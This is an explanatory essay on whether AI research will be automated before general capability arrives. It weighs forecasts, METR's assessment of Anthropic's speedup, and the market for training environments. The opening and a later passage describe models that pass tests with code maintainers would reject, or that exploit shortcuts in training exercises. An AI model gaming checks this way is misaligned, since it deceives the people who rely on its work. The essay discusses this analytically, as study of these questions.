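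In training, a model that passes the tests gets the full reward even if a maintainer would reject its code, so the reward doesn't teach it to tell acceptable code from code that only passes. This gap between passing tests and doing good work is probably wider in research, because programmers can add a test when they discover a new kind of bug, but nobody has a test for whether an experiment was worth running.

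### Does AI progress depend on open-ended research?

AI as Normal Technology concludes that agents will speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making models more efficient, but that this is unlikely to lead to explosive progress because the remaining work would limit the overall pace. For example, if agents did half of AI research 100 times as fast, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

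The best reply is that open-ended work may take up much less than half of researchers' time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most. If open-ended work took only 5% of researchers' time, the same agents could make research about 17 times as fast. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* similarly lists ideas and taste among AI agents' weaknesses but suggests that these may not matter much for automated research.

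People can also supply the judgement that agents lack while agents do the rest, so Paleka thinks agents can greatly speed up research without being able to do it alone.

However, the share of open-ended work may not stay small. The essay in AI as Normal Technology notes that the value of good training environments became clear only after companies had found a use for them. An agent working to improve scores on existing measures would not have suggested building them. As agents use up the improvements that are easy to measure, more of the remaining progress may depend on finding new things to measure. Nobody has good figures for the share of open-ended work, now or over time, so the study can't settle how fast AI will improve.

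### Original ideas in mathematics

General models have recently produced important new ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One example concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects every town, given the cost of building a road between various pairs of towns.

A method from 1995 has an expected running time that grows in proportion to the number of possible roads, but it makes random choices. The best method without random choices, from 2000, was slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed this factor. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, with minimal intellectual intervention from people, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

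In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says that even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding one that satisfies even 1% of them is as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems. Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. OpenAI included a version of the proof that a computer can check, but the written explanation was very hard to follow. After weeks of study with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz identified the main innovation as a new way of constructing codes.

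These results make it hard to argue that language models only recombine familiar ideas. They also provide a good argument for direct training. To find a long proof, a model has to give up on approaches that don't work and try others, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. If training with a reliable final check can teach this skill in mathematics, it may also teach it in AI research.

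But the agents in the shadow evaluations had ideas at the start and went wrong when they interpreted their experiments. In mathematics, a proof checker handles that step by rejecting faulty proofs, however convincing they look, and a correct proof covers every case. By contrast, an experimental result from a small network may not hold for a large one, and six failed alarms don't show that a seventh would fail.

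A reliable check also lets a company benefit from a model that usually fails. If a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of 100, then 500 attempts will almost certainly include a proof, and a computer can find it. If the model instead wrote 500 papers on personality traits, picking out the best would take the judgement that the model lacked when it wrote them.

Famous mathematical problems also pose a precise question, and mathematicians have often agreed for decades that the answer matters. Success on them is therefore most relevant to the parts of AI research closest to mathematics, such as finding faster algorithms, and to experiments with a quick and reliable measurement. A training-speed contest has such a measurement, since anyone can rerun the winning program and time it. For the question about personality, researchers who had spent months on it judged the work instead.

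## What do AI companies' own choices and results show?

AI companies know how much training on research tasks improves their models, but they publish very little about it. People on both sides of the debate therefore look for evidence in what the companies buy and how fast their models improve.

### Why pay for lessons in PowerPoint?

By late 2025, AI companies were buying training environments in which models practised using websites and building financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Dwarkesh Patel says these purchases suggest that the companies expect their models to keep generalising poorly. He argues that teaching models each program beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

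Patel doubts that an automated AI researcher trained this way could invent a better way to learn. He adds that the purchases don't fit that plan, because you don't need a consultant's skill with slides to "automate Ilya" (Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI). A company that expected to have an automated Sutskever soon would have little reason to pay for that skill.

Another objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one workplace. He recalls a dinner where a biologist said her recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for this. But each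 laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a new training process for the next laboratory, and another for the biologist's next small task.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng similarly writes that models struggle to use simple websites reliably even after pretraining on the public web, so developers build many environments for a narrow set of tasks. He still expects progress to remain rapid because of these piecemeal improvements and the limited generalising that models already do.

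The purchases are good evidence that 2025 models couldn't learn unfamiliar software well enough without practice. They are weaker evidence of what companies expected to happen two or three years later, because a company that hopes to automate research in 2028 may still want to sell a model that makes slides in 2026. Poor generalisation would also be a problem for both routes, because it would make practice on scored tasks less likely to teach research taste and broad training less likely to produce a good researcher without practice on research.

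### Developers who want to automate themselves

Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, takes the opposite view, that every developer serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. He thinks other abilities are worth working on only to raise capital or earn money, at least until work on AI research starts to bring diminishing returns. He points out that many people expected 2025 to be the year of the AI agent, but when he wrote, coding agents were almost the only competent ones companies had produced.

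Paleka therefore expects the automation of AI research to advance fairly steadily, because companies push on it all the time. A teacher or a fiction writer would notice little for a while, then see a more abrupt change once companies had automated their own work and turned to other jobs. Until then, public models would be much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be with a little more effort.

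Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing supports Paleka's reading. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so this isn't neutral evidence of Anthropic's priorities, but it is a surprisingly direct statement of them.

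Paleka's claim is hard to disprove, though, because he can explain any spending on other skills as a way to earn money. Even a company that spent 90% of its environment budget on office work would fit the claim. The claim also describes the companies' goal but not their method. A developer could care only about AI research and still decide that broad training was the best way to automate it.

### What customers pay for

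A simpler explanation for the spreadsheets and slides is that customers want them. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September. These companies employ many people who make spreadsheets, as well as programmers.

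At the rate of early 2026, this revenue would come to $32.6 billion a year. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending roughly $1 billion on environments, which is about 3% of that. A company could sensibly spend that much on office skills even if it expected the environments to be obsolete in two years.

This explanation greatly weakens Patel's inference about what companies believe, although it doesn't explain why models need the practice. It's also compatible with Paleka's view, because revenue pays for research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the first months of 2026. He notes that more revenue means more money for computation. An Excel environment can therefore help a company automate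 AI research even if it teaches the model nothing about research.

### The market in training environments

In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, count more than 35 companies selling RL environments as of January 2026. Almost all are young start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

| Product | How suppliers make it | Reported price or scale |
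|---|---|---|
| Copies of websites | Developers rebuild the interface of a site such as DoorDash | About $20,000 each; OpenAI has bought hundreds |
| Copies of workplace software | Developers imitate programs such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce, and can combine several in one task | Not public |
| Coding tasks | Software turns past changes to real programs into exercises | DeepSeek used 24,667 for its V3.2 model |
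| Expert tasks | Doctors, lawyers and others write problems, solutions and grading criteria | Surge, a large supplier of experts, has revenue close to $1 billion a year |
| Machine-learning tasks | Engineers supply data, a computer and a grader | Not public |

At $20,000 each, 300 website copies would cost $6 million. OpenAI pays once and can reuse the copies for later models. It also keeps records of the models' attempts, which it can add to the next model's training text.

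Coding environments are the most sought after, and software can produce them automatically. SWE-rebench, a public collection, starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs and selects those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program. The software then runs the tests before and after the change, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and every test that passed before still passes. About 21,000 tasks remain, or roughly 5%. SWE-smith gets more tasks out of each program by planting bugs in it. Kourabi and Dylan Patel believe demand is so high that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their private code.

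The cost of computation gives a rough idea of how much a good task is worth. Redwood Research guesses that one attempt at a hard coding task costs between $0.10 and $1, and that a model might make 100 to 1,000 attempts. The computation for each task would then cost between $10 and $1,000, so it would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task. Tasks that involve training a network can cost far more per attempt, which would justify spending more to build each task but also limits how many a company can use.

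The large developers buy training data and environments in different ways. Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers and is often a new supplier's first customer, probably because competition between suppliers keeps prices down. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and it is building its own team of experts. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose what to buy. They have mostly wanted coding and computer-use environments, and are particularly interested in machine-learning tasks.

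That interest is the clearest sign of spending aimed directly at AI research in Kourabi and Dylan Patel's account, but they give no figure for it. Even an exact budget for coding environments wouldn't show how much was meant for AI research, because better coding models help both paying customers and the company's own researchers. Spending has also started to spread to photography, music and design. Those purchases are hard to explain as practice for AI research, though they could still earn money.

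### Would better environments cause a jump?

Mechanize's founders argue that poor environments hold reinforcement learning back. If they are right, progress might jump once companies have good ones. Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting such a jump in a 2025 essay for Redwood Research. He thought companies had been getting better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and that these had produced a substantial part of the progress in that period. Anyone who extended the trend was therefore already assuming that environments would keep improving.

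Greenblatt argued more generally that a steady trend is made of many separate advances, each of which seems like a huge deal to the people working on it, and that progress would slow without new ones. A company that suddenly puts more people on environments also has to take them off other work that was probably almost as useful. He counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that had massively broken the trend: training deep networks at a large scale, and possibly large-scale pretraining on text. He didn't rule out another, but thought better environments probably wouldn't be it.

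He also considered whether AI might set off a rapid cycle of improvement by building its own environments. He expected AI's role in building them to grow gradually, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before being able to build excellent ones alone.

Checking his argument against 2026 depends on which trend we use. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original estimate was that this length doubled every 7 months, but for more recent models it has doubled about every 3.5 months. Over a year, these rates give

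2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8

so the horizon grows about 3 times as long in a year at the old rate and about 11 times as long at the new one. The faster rate dates from 2024, when companies were beginning to scale up reinforcement learning on reasoning. Greenblatt acknowledged that this scale-up had probably pushed 2025 somewhat above the trend.

A clearer jump came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI hadn't helped them significantly. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, which would fit his view that environments weren't going to cause a jump. Anthropic has kept the details secret, though, so outsiders can't rule out that environments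 contributed.

Greenblatt's default expectation of steady progress has been less accurate. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Research as a whole would speed up by less. By autumn, however, METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed.

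### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, and about 15 interviews with important staff.

The main measurement uses an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, modelled on one from Epoch AI. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

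Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October. Including the newest results from unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a single step no longer explained the pattern well. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have found one because they hoped to.

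METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It put about 80% of the present acceleration down to the use of AI, as Infobae reports, while stressing that this figure is very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the added speed, the rate without AI would be

1 + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2

times the old one. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

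METR was cautious because its index relies on easily checked tasks and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computation would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion. It changed its mind about these limits several times as more information came in.

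Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

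This concern is reasonable, but the missing evidence is what people arguing about the two routes would most like to see. METR had historical figures for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, which might show how much each contributed. AI now does much of the work of building environments, so some of the speedup that METR credits to AI may have come through better environments. If so, Greenblatt was right that environments alone don't cause a jump, but too cautious about what happens when AI helps make them.

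### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR reviewed the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

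According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic then warned in an amended prospectus that it might imminently meet the threshold for doubling. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

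Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. So the announcement is a forecast by the people with the best data, and it adds only a little to METR's measurements. A company could also reach the threshold without an AI that can do research alone, if AI assistants made its human researchers fast enough.

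### General models with a great deal of practice in code

Anthropic's acceleration is roughly what supporters of either route would expect. Supporters of the general route can point out that Claude is broadly trained and also writes reports, answers medical questions and operates a robot. Supporters of the narrow route can answer that Anthropic has trained Claude heavily on coding, which is a large part of AI research, and that companies have been buying machine-learning environments.

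OpenAI's models seem to offer more support for practice. Kourabi and Dylan Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its progress came entirely from later training. This is strong evidence that a company can make a lot of progress by adding practice to an existing pretrained model. But the practice included mathematics, web browsing and much else besides code, so it was closer to a weighted mix than to a collection of machine-learning tasks. And if Greenblatt's guess about Mythos is right, one of the largest jumps of 2026 came from pretraining.

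## Which comes first, automated AI research or general capability?

An AI company could train a system only to do AI research, then leave it to invent whatever is still needed for a system that can do every job, such as the ability to pick up an unfamiliar job in a few weeks. The shortest forecasts depend on this strategic case for the narrow route. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writes that a company with an AI that can take over research would use it to build better AIs, and would quickly have one that can do all white-collar work.

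The plan to automate AI research first could fail if a system without general ability can't do the research that would create that ability, or if the research needs experience of the outside world that an AI can't get inside a data centre.

### Learning to learn chess

Some sceptics think it is a mistake to treat machine-learning research as a single skill from which all the others will follow. They expect the best AI at any given job to come from practice at that job. To them, automating research first is like trying to become a chess grandmaster by mastering the general skill of learning chess, then studying chess itself for an hour.

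But a chess player has one goal, and an AI company has thousands. Suppose it costs 100 units of computation to train a model directly on one skill, while a general learner costs 2,000 units to build and then needs only 10 for each skill. For *n* skills, the general learner is cheaper when

2,000 + 10*n* < 100*n*

which means 23 skills or more. The same investment would be a waste for the chess player and a bargain for a company with customers in every industry.

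Evolution built a general learner first. A person can become good at chess in a few years only because the human brain evolved over a far longer time, and selecting early animals for chess would have achieved nothing. This supports developing learning ability before particular skills. However, it supports starting with general capability at least as much as starting with automated AI research, since our ancestors faced a wide variety of problems and never practised designing brains.

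An AI might also teach itself one subject after another. It only has to be able to set a problem and recognise the answer, which is often easier than solving the problem. For example, an AI reading about plant disease might find that it can't explain why two similar moulds need different sprays. It could turn this into an exercise, practise until it gets such questions right, and then be able to set harder ones. A better learning algorithm would do this far more efficiently, but a company with plenty of AI labour could use the slower method.

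Writing a good training exercise may require expertise that the AI lacks. For example, if every diseased leaf in a set of photographs lies on a dark table, a model can get a perfect score by recognising the table, and the AI that wrote the exercise has to notice that this won't help in a field. Some teaching skills, such as spotting an unstable training run, carry over between subjects, but knowing which lessons to draw from experience may not. Training on each subject also takes computation, so a company might end up with models that can learn any given skill, but not enough computation to teach them every skill.

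### Can a poor learner invent a better one?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that a million copies of an automated researcher could work out how to build general intelligence if they lacked a child's ability to learn. He thought AI might need another five to ten years of progress to learn on the job as well as people do.

Taken literally, this objection fails, because engineers often build machines that can do things the engineers themselves can't. But research is itself a kind of learning on the job. After a hundred failed experiments, a good researcher has a sense of which ideas are worth trying again, and an agent that starts each session with only its notes may have much less of that sense. The objection is therefore more convincing when the AI has to do the research alone.

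The reader who thought 5 to 15 years of work might shrink to 1 to 3 was imagining a future Claude that writes nearly all the code, analyses results well and suggests follow-up experiments, while people still supply some of the judgement. Research would then go five times as fast as it does now, which is possible only if the work people still do at their old pace takes up no more than a fifth of today's research time. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was about twice the earlier speed, so the speedup has begun but is still far from fivefold.

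The same reply suggests that many copies could collect data together. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, and the job takes a person one year to learn. If 20,000 copies work in different offices, they collect 1,000 years of experience in

1,000 years / 20,000 = 0.05 years ≈ 18 days

The copies could also report which skills they lacked, so that other AIs could build environments for practising them. A single copy would still learn slowly, but together the company's AIs would learn new jobs faster than people do.

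This works only for jobs that many copies can do at once. The reader's own exception was winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel also points out that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their clients, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If 20,000 copies learned only as much as 500 with completely different experiences, the 18 days would become two years.

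Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AIs to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In autumn 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics, and replies that the model solved the problem without being able to do either.

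Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a concept such as the group more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain why it works. Patel also thinks that persistence and wide reading can produce major advances. His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but many of them had already seen the value of attention, its main ingredient, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes they could have invented it two years earlier.

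If learning on the job is an invention like the transformer, a tireless and well-read AI might work out how to build a system that learns this way, even if it can't do so itself. But inventions look easier in hindsight, and the transformer had an obvious test, because its inventors only had to show that it translated better. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes tests for general learning too. A company could measure how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or check whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

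Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't exploit is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that better ways of learning usually improve results on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, works well for both predicting text and generating images, and methods researchers developed for reasoning about school mathematics and simple code became useful in many other fields.

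Earlier attempts to automate machine learning are less encouraging. Google's VeLO optimizer learned from thousands of small training runs but did poorly on large models and long runs. An automated researcher that improved a learning method by testing it on video games might produce one that works well on other tasks, like the transformer, or one that doesn't, like VeLO. The researcher would need a very different kind of test to find out which.

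### Would an isolated AI improve only at tests?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that a data centre can't supply that test for most of the work people do. He makes an exception for coding, because code is text and AI companies use it themselves. He therefore allows that they may automate AI research, but denies that AI with superhuman ability in every field would follow soon afterwards.

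He starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he points to the uneven abilities of current models, which can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize's account of its work, in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one observed failure. If companies have to fix failures one at a time, he sees no reason why models' abilities should suddenly even out once AI does the research.

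The experiments on small models mostly support his view, since practice in one environment raised average scores in others by only about 3 points. Stronger models seem to do better. Claude learned to operate a robot without concerted training for it, although it did so by writing programs, which it had practised a great deal. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said it was hard to find a field where models hadn't improved a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos, even among fields that are hard to grade, though he doesn't claim that they match professionals in all of them. Practice clearly matters, but it may not have to be at the same job.

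Reed then argues that AI companies don't have the data for practising most jobs, and that in most cases nobody does. Programmers leave a record of the work itself, whereas the internet has only descriptions of most other work and advice about it. Learning a job from these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed says Claude can write compellingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still need examples to learn from.

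This is convincing for an AI that never leaves the data centre, but an AI that learned faster could start a job without data about the company and learn from what it collected there, as a new employee does in the first few weeks. For example, Greenblatt thinks a current model can understand a very large codebase in an hour about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as someone who has spent two years. He guesses that the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025 could only match a person who had spent about a day on it.

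Greenblatt would extend this ability by training models in many environments where they must learn quickly with limited resources and where a mistake can leave them much worse off. Such a model might start at a chip factory knowing little about it and learn the job there. However, his best evidence comes from code, which Reed treats as an exception.

Reed argues against relying on simulation to supply the missing practice, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a job it doesn't understand. Even in programming, automatic tests are an imperfect guide, because maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed them. A simulated election would be a much worse guide to winning a real one. Reed also uses an argument from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek that people reveal what they want through what they choose, so some of the information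 a business needs doesn't exist until customers have chosen. He compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, where the plans he spends weeks making fail within minutes of meeting real opponents.

The argument about customers applies well to a new product or an election, but less well to designing a chip or a motor, where the behaviour of the parts doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A simulation can also be useful without predicting real opponents, because a player who had practised against thousands of varied invented ones might adapt quickly when a plan failed. Somebody would still have to check this in a real game, and Reed could fairly say that the real learning starts with that check.

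Reed concludes that AI will become generally superhuman only through slow and expensive deployment across the economy, and that an isolated AI would only raise its test scores. The weakest part of this conclusion is the assumption that AI would be isolated, since more than half of the largest American companies already pay Anthropic for its models, although they may not share their data. Reed also concedes that an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras. One reader of his essay expects companies to deploy AI first in industries where it is easy, and thinks general skill might appear suddenly once models have enough data.

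Reed's argument is a good reason to expect some delay between automated research and general capability, but we can't infer from it how long the delay would be. A company that was already deploying thousands of agents when it automated research would have a much shorter delay than one that started deploying them afterwards. An AI could also become very powerful before the delay was over. In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with little chance of competing with it.

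### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The first is automated AI research, which it defines as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, later milestone is an AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that the first would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that the second would arrive before 2028.

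The group's forecasts had moved more slowly earlier in the year. In spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding (the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened) from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the forecast dates only slightly earlier but adopted a new method. The old method extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can do, but nobody knew what length would amount to automating a programmer's job.

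Their new favourite measure was uplift, *u*, which is how many times as fast a company's programmers work with AI as without it. They estimated how long *u* − 1 takes to double and extended that trend. For example, if programmers are now 1.5 times as fast, *u* − 1 is 0.5. After three doublings it is 4, so programmers are five times as fast. This method avoids the question of task length, but it depends on good estimates of uplift, which often come from the programmers themselves.

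The group changed its forecasts a great deal after METR's report on Anthropic. From METR's figures, it estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive model. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for automated research from about 2030 to 2027.

The November update extrapolates the new data in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. The rising share of Anthropic's research that AI handles gives late 2027, and staff's own reports of their productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the data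 comes from one company.

This forecast is compatible with either route to an AI researcher, since it starts from the measured effect of models that had both broad training and heavy practice in code. Its boldest assumption is that an all-round expert would follow soon after automated research. Suppose a forecaster gives automated research a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the all-round expert a 45% chance. If the expert can't come first, it arrives by that date in three quarters of the cases where automated research does. Such a short gap leaves almost no time for the slow deployment that Reed thinks is necessary.

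In August, Greenblatt gave later dates of about 2030 or 2031 for fully automated AI research and about 2033 for an AI that beats all humans on the job. Yet he said that if he saw research fully automated, he would expect such an AI within about a year. These estimates are compatible, as an example with three equally likely futures shows.

| Future | AI research automated | AI beats all humans on the job | Gap |
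|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| B | 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |
| C | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the median gap is one year.

Greenblatt expects four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after research becomes automated. Computing power couldn't grow fast enough for that, so nearly all of the progress would have to come from better methods. He estimates that 2026 methods, with the same amount of training computation as GPT-3, would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4. From such comparisons, he estimates that five years of overall progress on a fixed supply of chips would require about eight years' worth of improvement in methods. His forecast assumes direct practice on research tasks, a wide mix of other environments, and good transfer from both. METR later found a larger speedup than he had expected for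 2026, which by itself suggests earlier dates.

Ege Erdil has been much more cautious. In 2025, he estimated that AI would automate all remote work in about 2045, and he told Patel that he meant literally everything. He thought people who expected this by 2027 or 2030 were simply extending trend lines. His forecast fits his view that AI will automate much ordinary work before it automates research. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 by November 2026. This may not be the same milestone, but he seems to have moved his forecast about five years earlier, while others moved theirs to within a year or two of the present.

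| Forecaster | AI research automated | General capability | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Automated research supplies the missing abilities within months |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | About 2030–31 | About 2033 | Practice on research and other tasks transfers well |
| Patel, November 2026 | Within a couple of years | By 2030 | Better learning methods improve AI at nearly everything |
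| Erdil, 2025 | No separate date here | About 2045, for all remote work | Automation spreads through the economy before AI takes over research |
| Erdil, November 2026 | No separate date here | 2040, for full automation | Faster research on a fixed supply of chips probably won't sustain itself |

### Will the feedback loop keep going?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up its own development when the supply of chips and outside data stays roughly fixed. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. A simple calculation shows why their answers lead to such different dates. Suppose each improvement in AI lets AI researchers make a further improvement *r* times as large. An initial improvement of 1 then leads to a total of

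1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the loop doubles the initial gain and fades away. If *r* is 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. If *r* is 1 or more, the improvements don't shrink at all until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The findings are less informative about the second. Anthropic doubled its speed without running short of chips, which rules out the strictest views about computing limits, but the limits could still appear later. Some improvements may also be discoverable only in larger models. Davidson therefore thinks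 it much more likely than before that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow.

Reed's argument raises a further problem, because this loop measures AI by an index of benchmark scores. *r* could be above 1 for the index while ability at real jobs lagged behind. Ramez Naam offers some evidence of this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Some of the difference could come from researchers giving agents messier work as the agents improved.

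Automation could advance rapidly and still fall short of general capability, as Nathan Lambert (2026) forecasts in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman at running large numbers of chips within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. In his view, good ideas will become more valuable as engineering becomes easier, and AI companies will still be short of them.

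Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, in a letter of 30 November, that AI could speed up AI development considerably in 2027. They also listed three things that might slow it: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. The lack of data is close to Reed's concern, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed partly because they misread ambiguous results.

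Forecasters who take the danger seriously disagree about how near it is. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even most people in the AI safety community think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

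### How weak transfer would change the dates

The effect of Reed's argument on a forecast depends on how much of general capability requires experience of the outside world. Suppose that when AI research becomes automated, AI still needs *G* years of progress at today's pace to become generally capable. A share *f* of that progress depends on outside experience. If automated research goes *s* times as fast as today's, and companies collect experience *d* times as fast, the remaining time is

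*T* = *G* × ((1 − *f*) / *s* + *f* / *d*)

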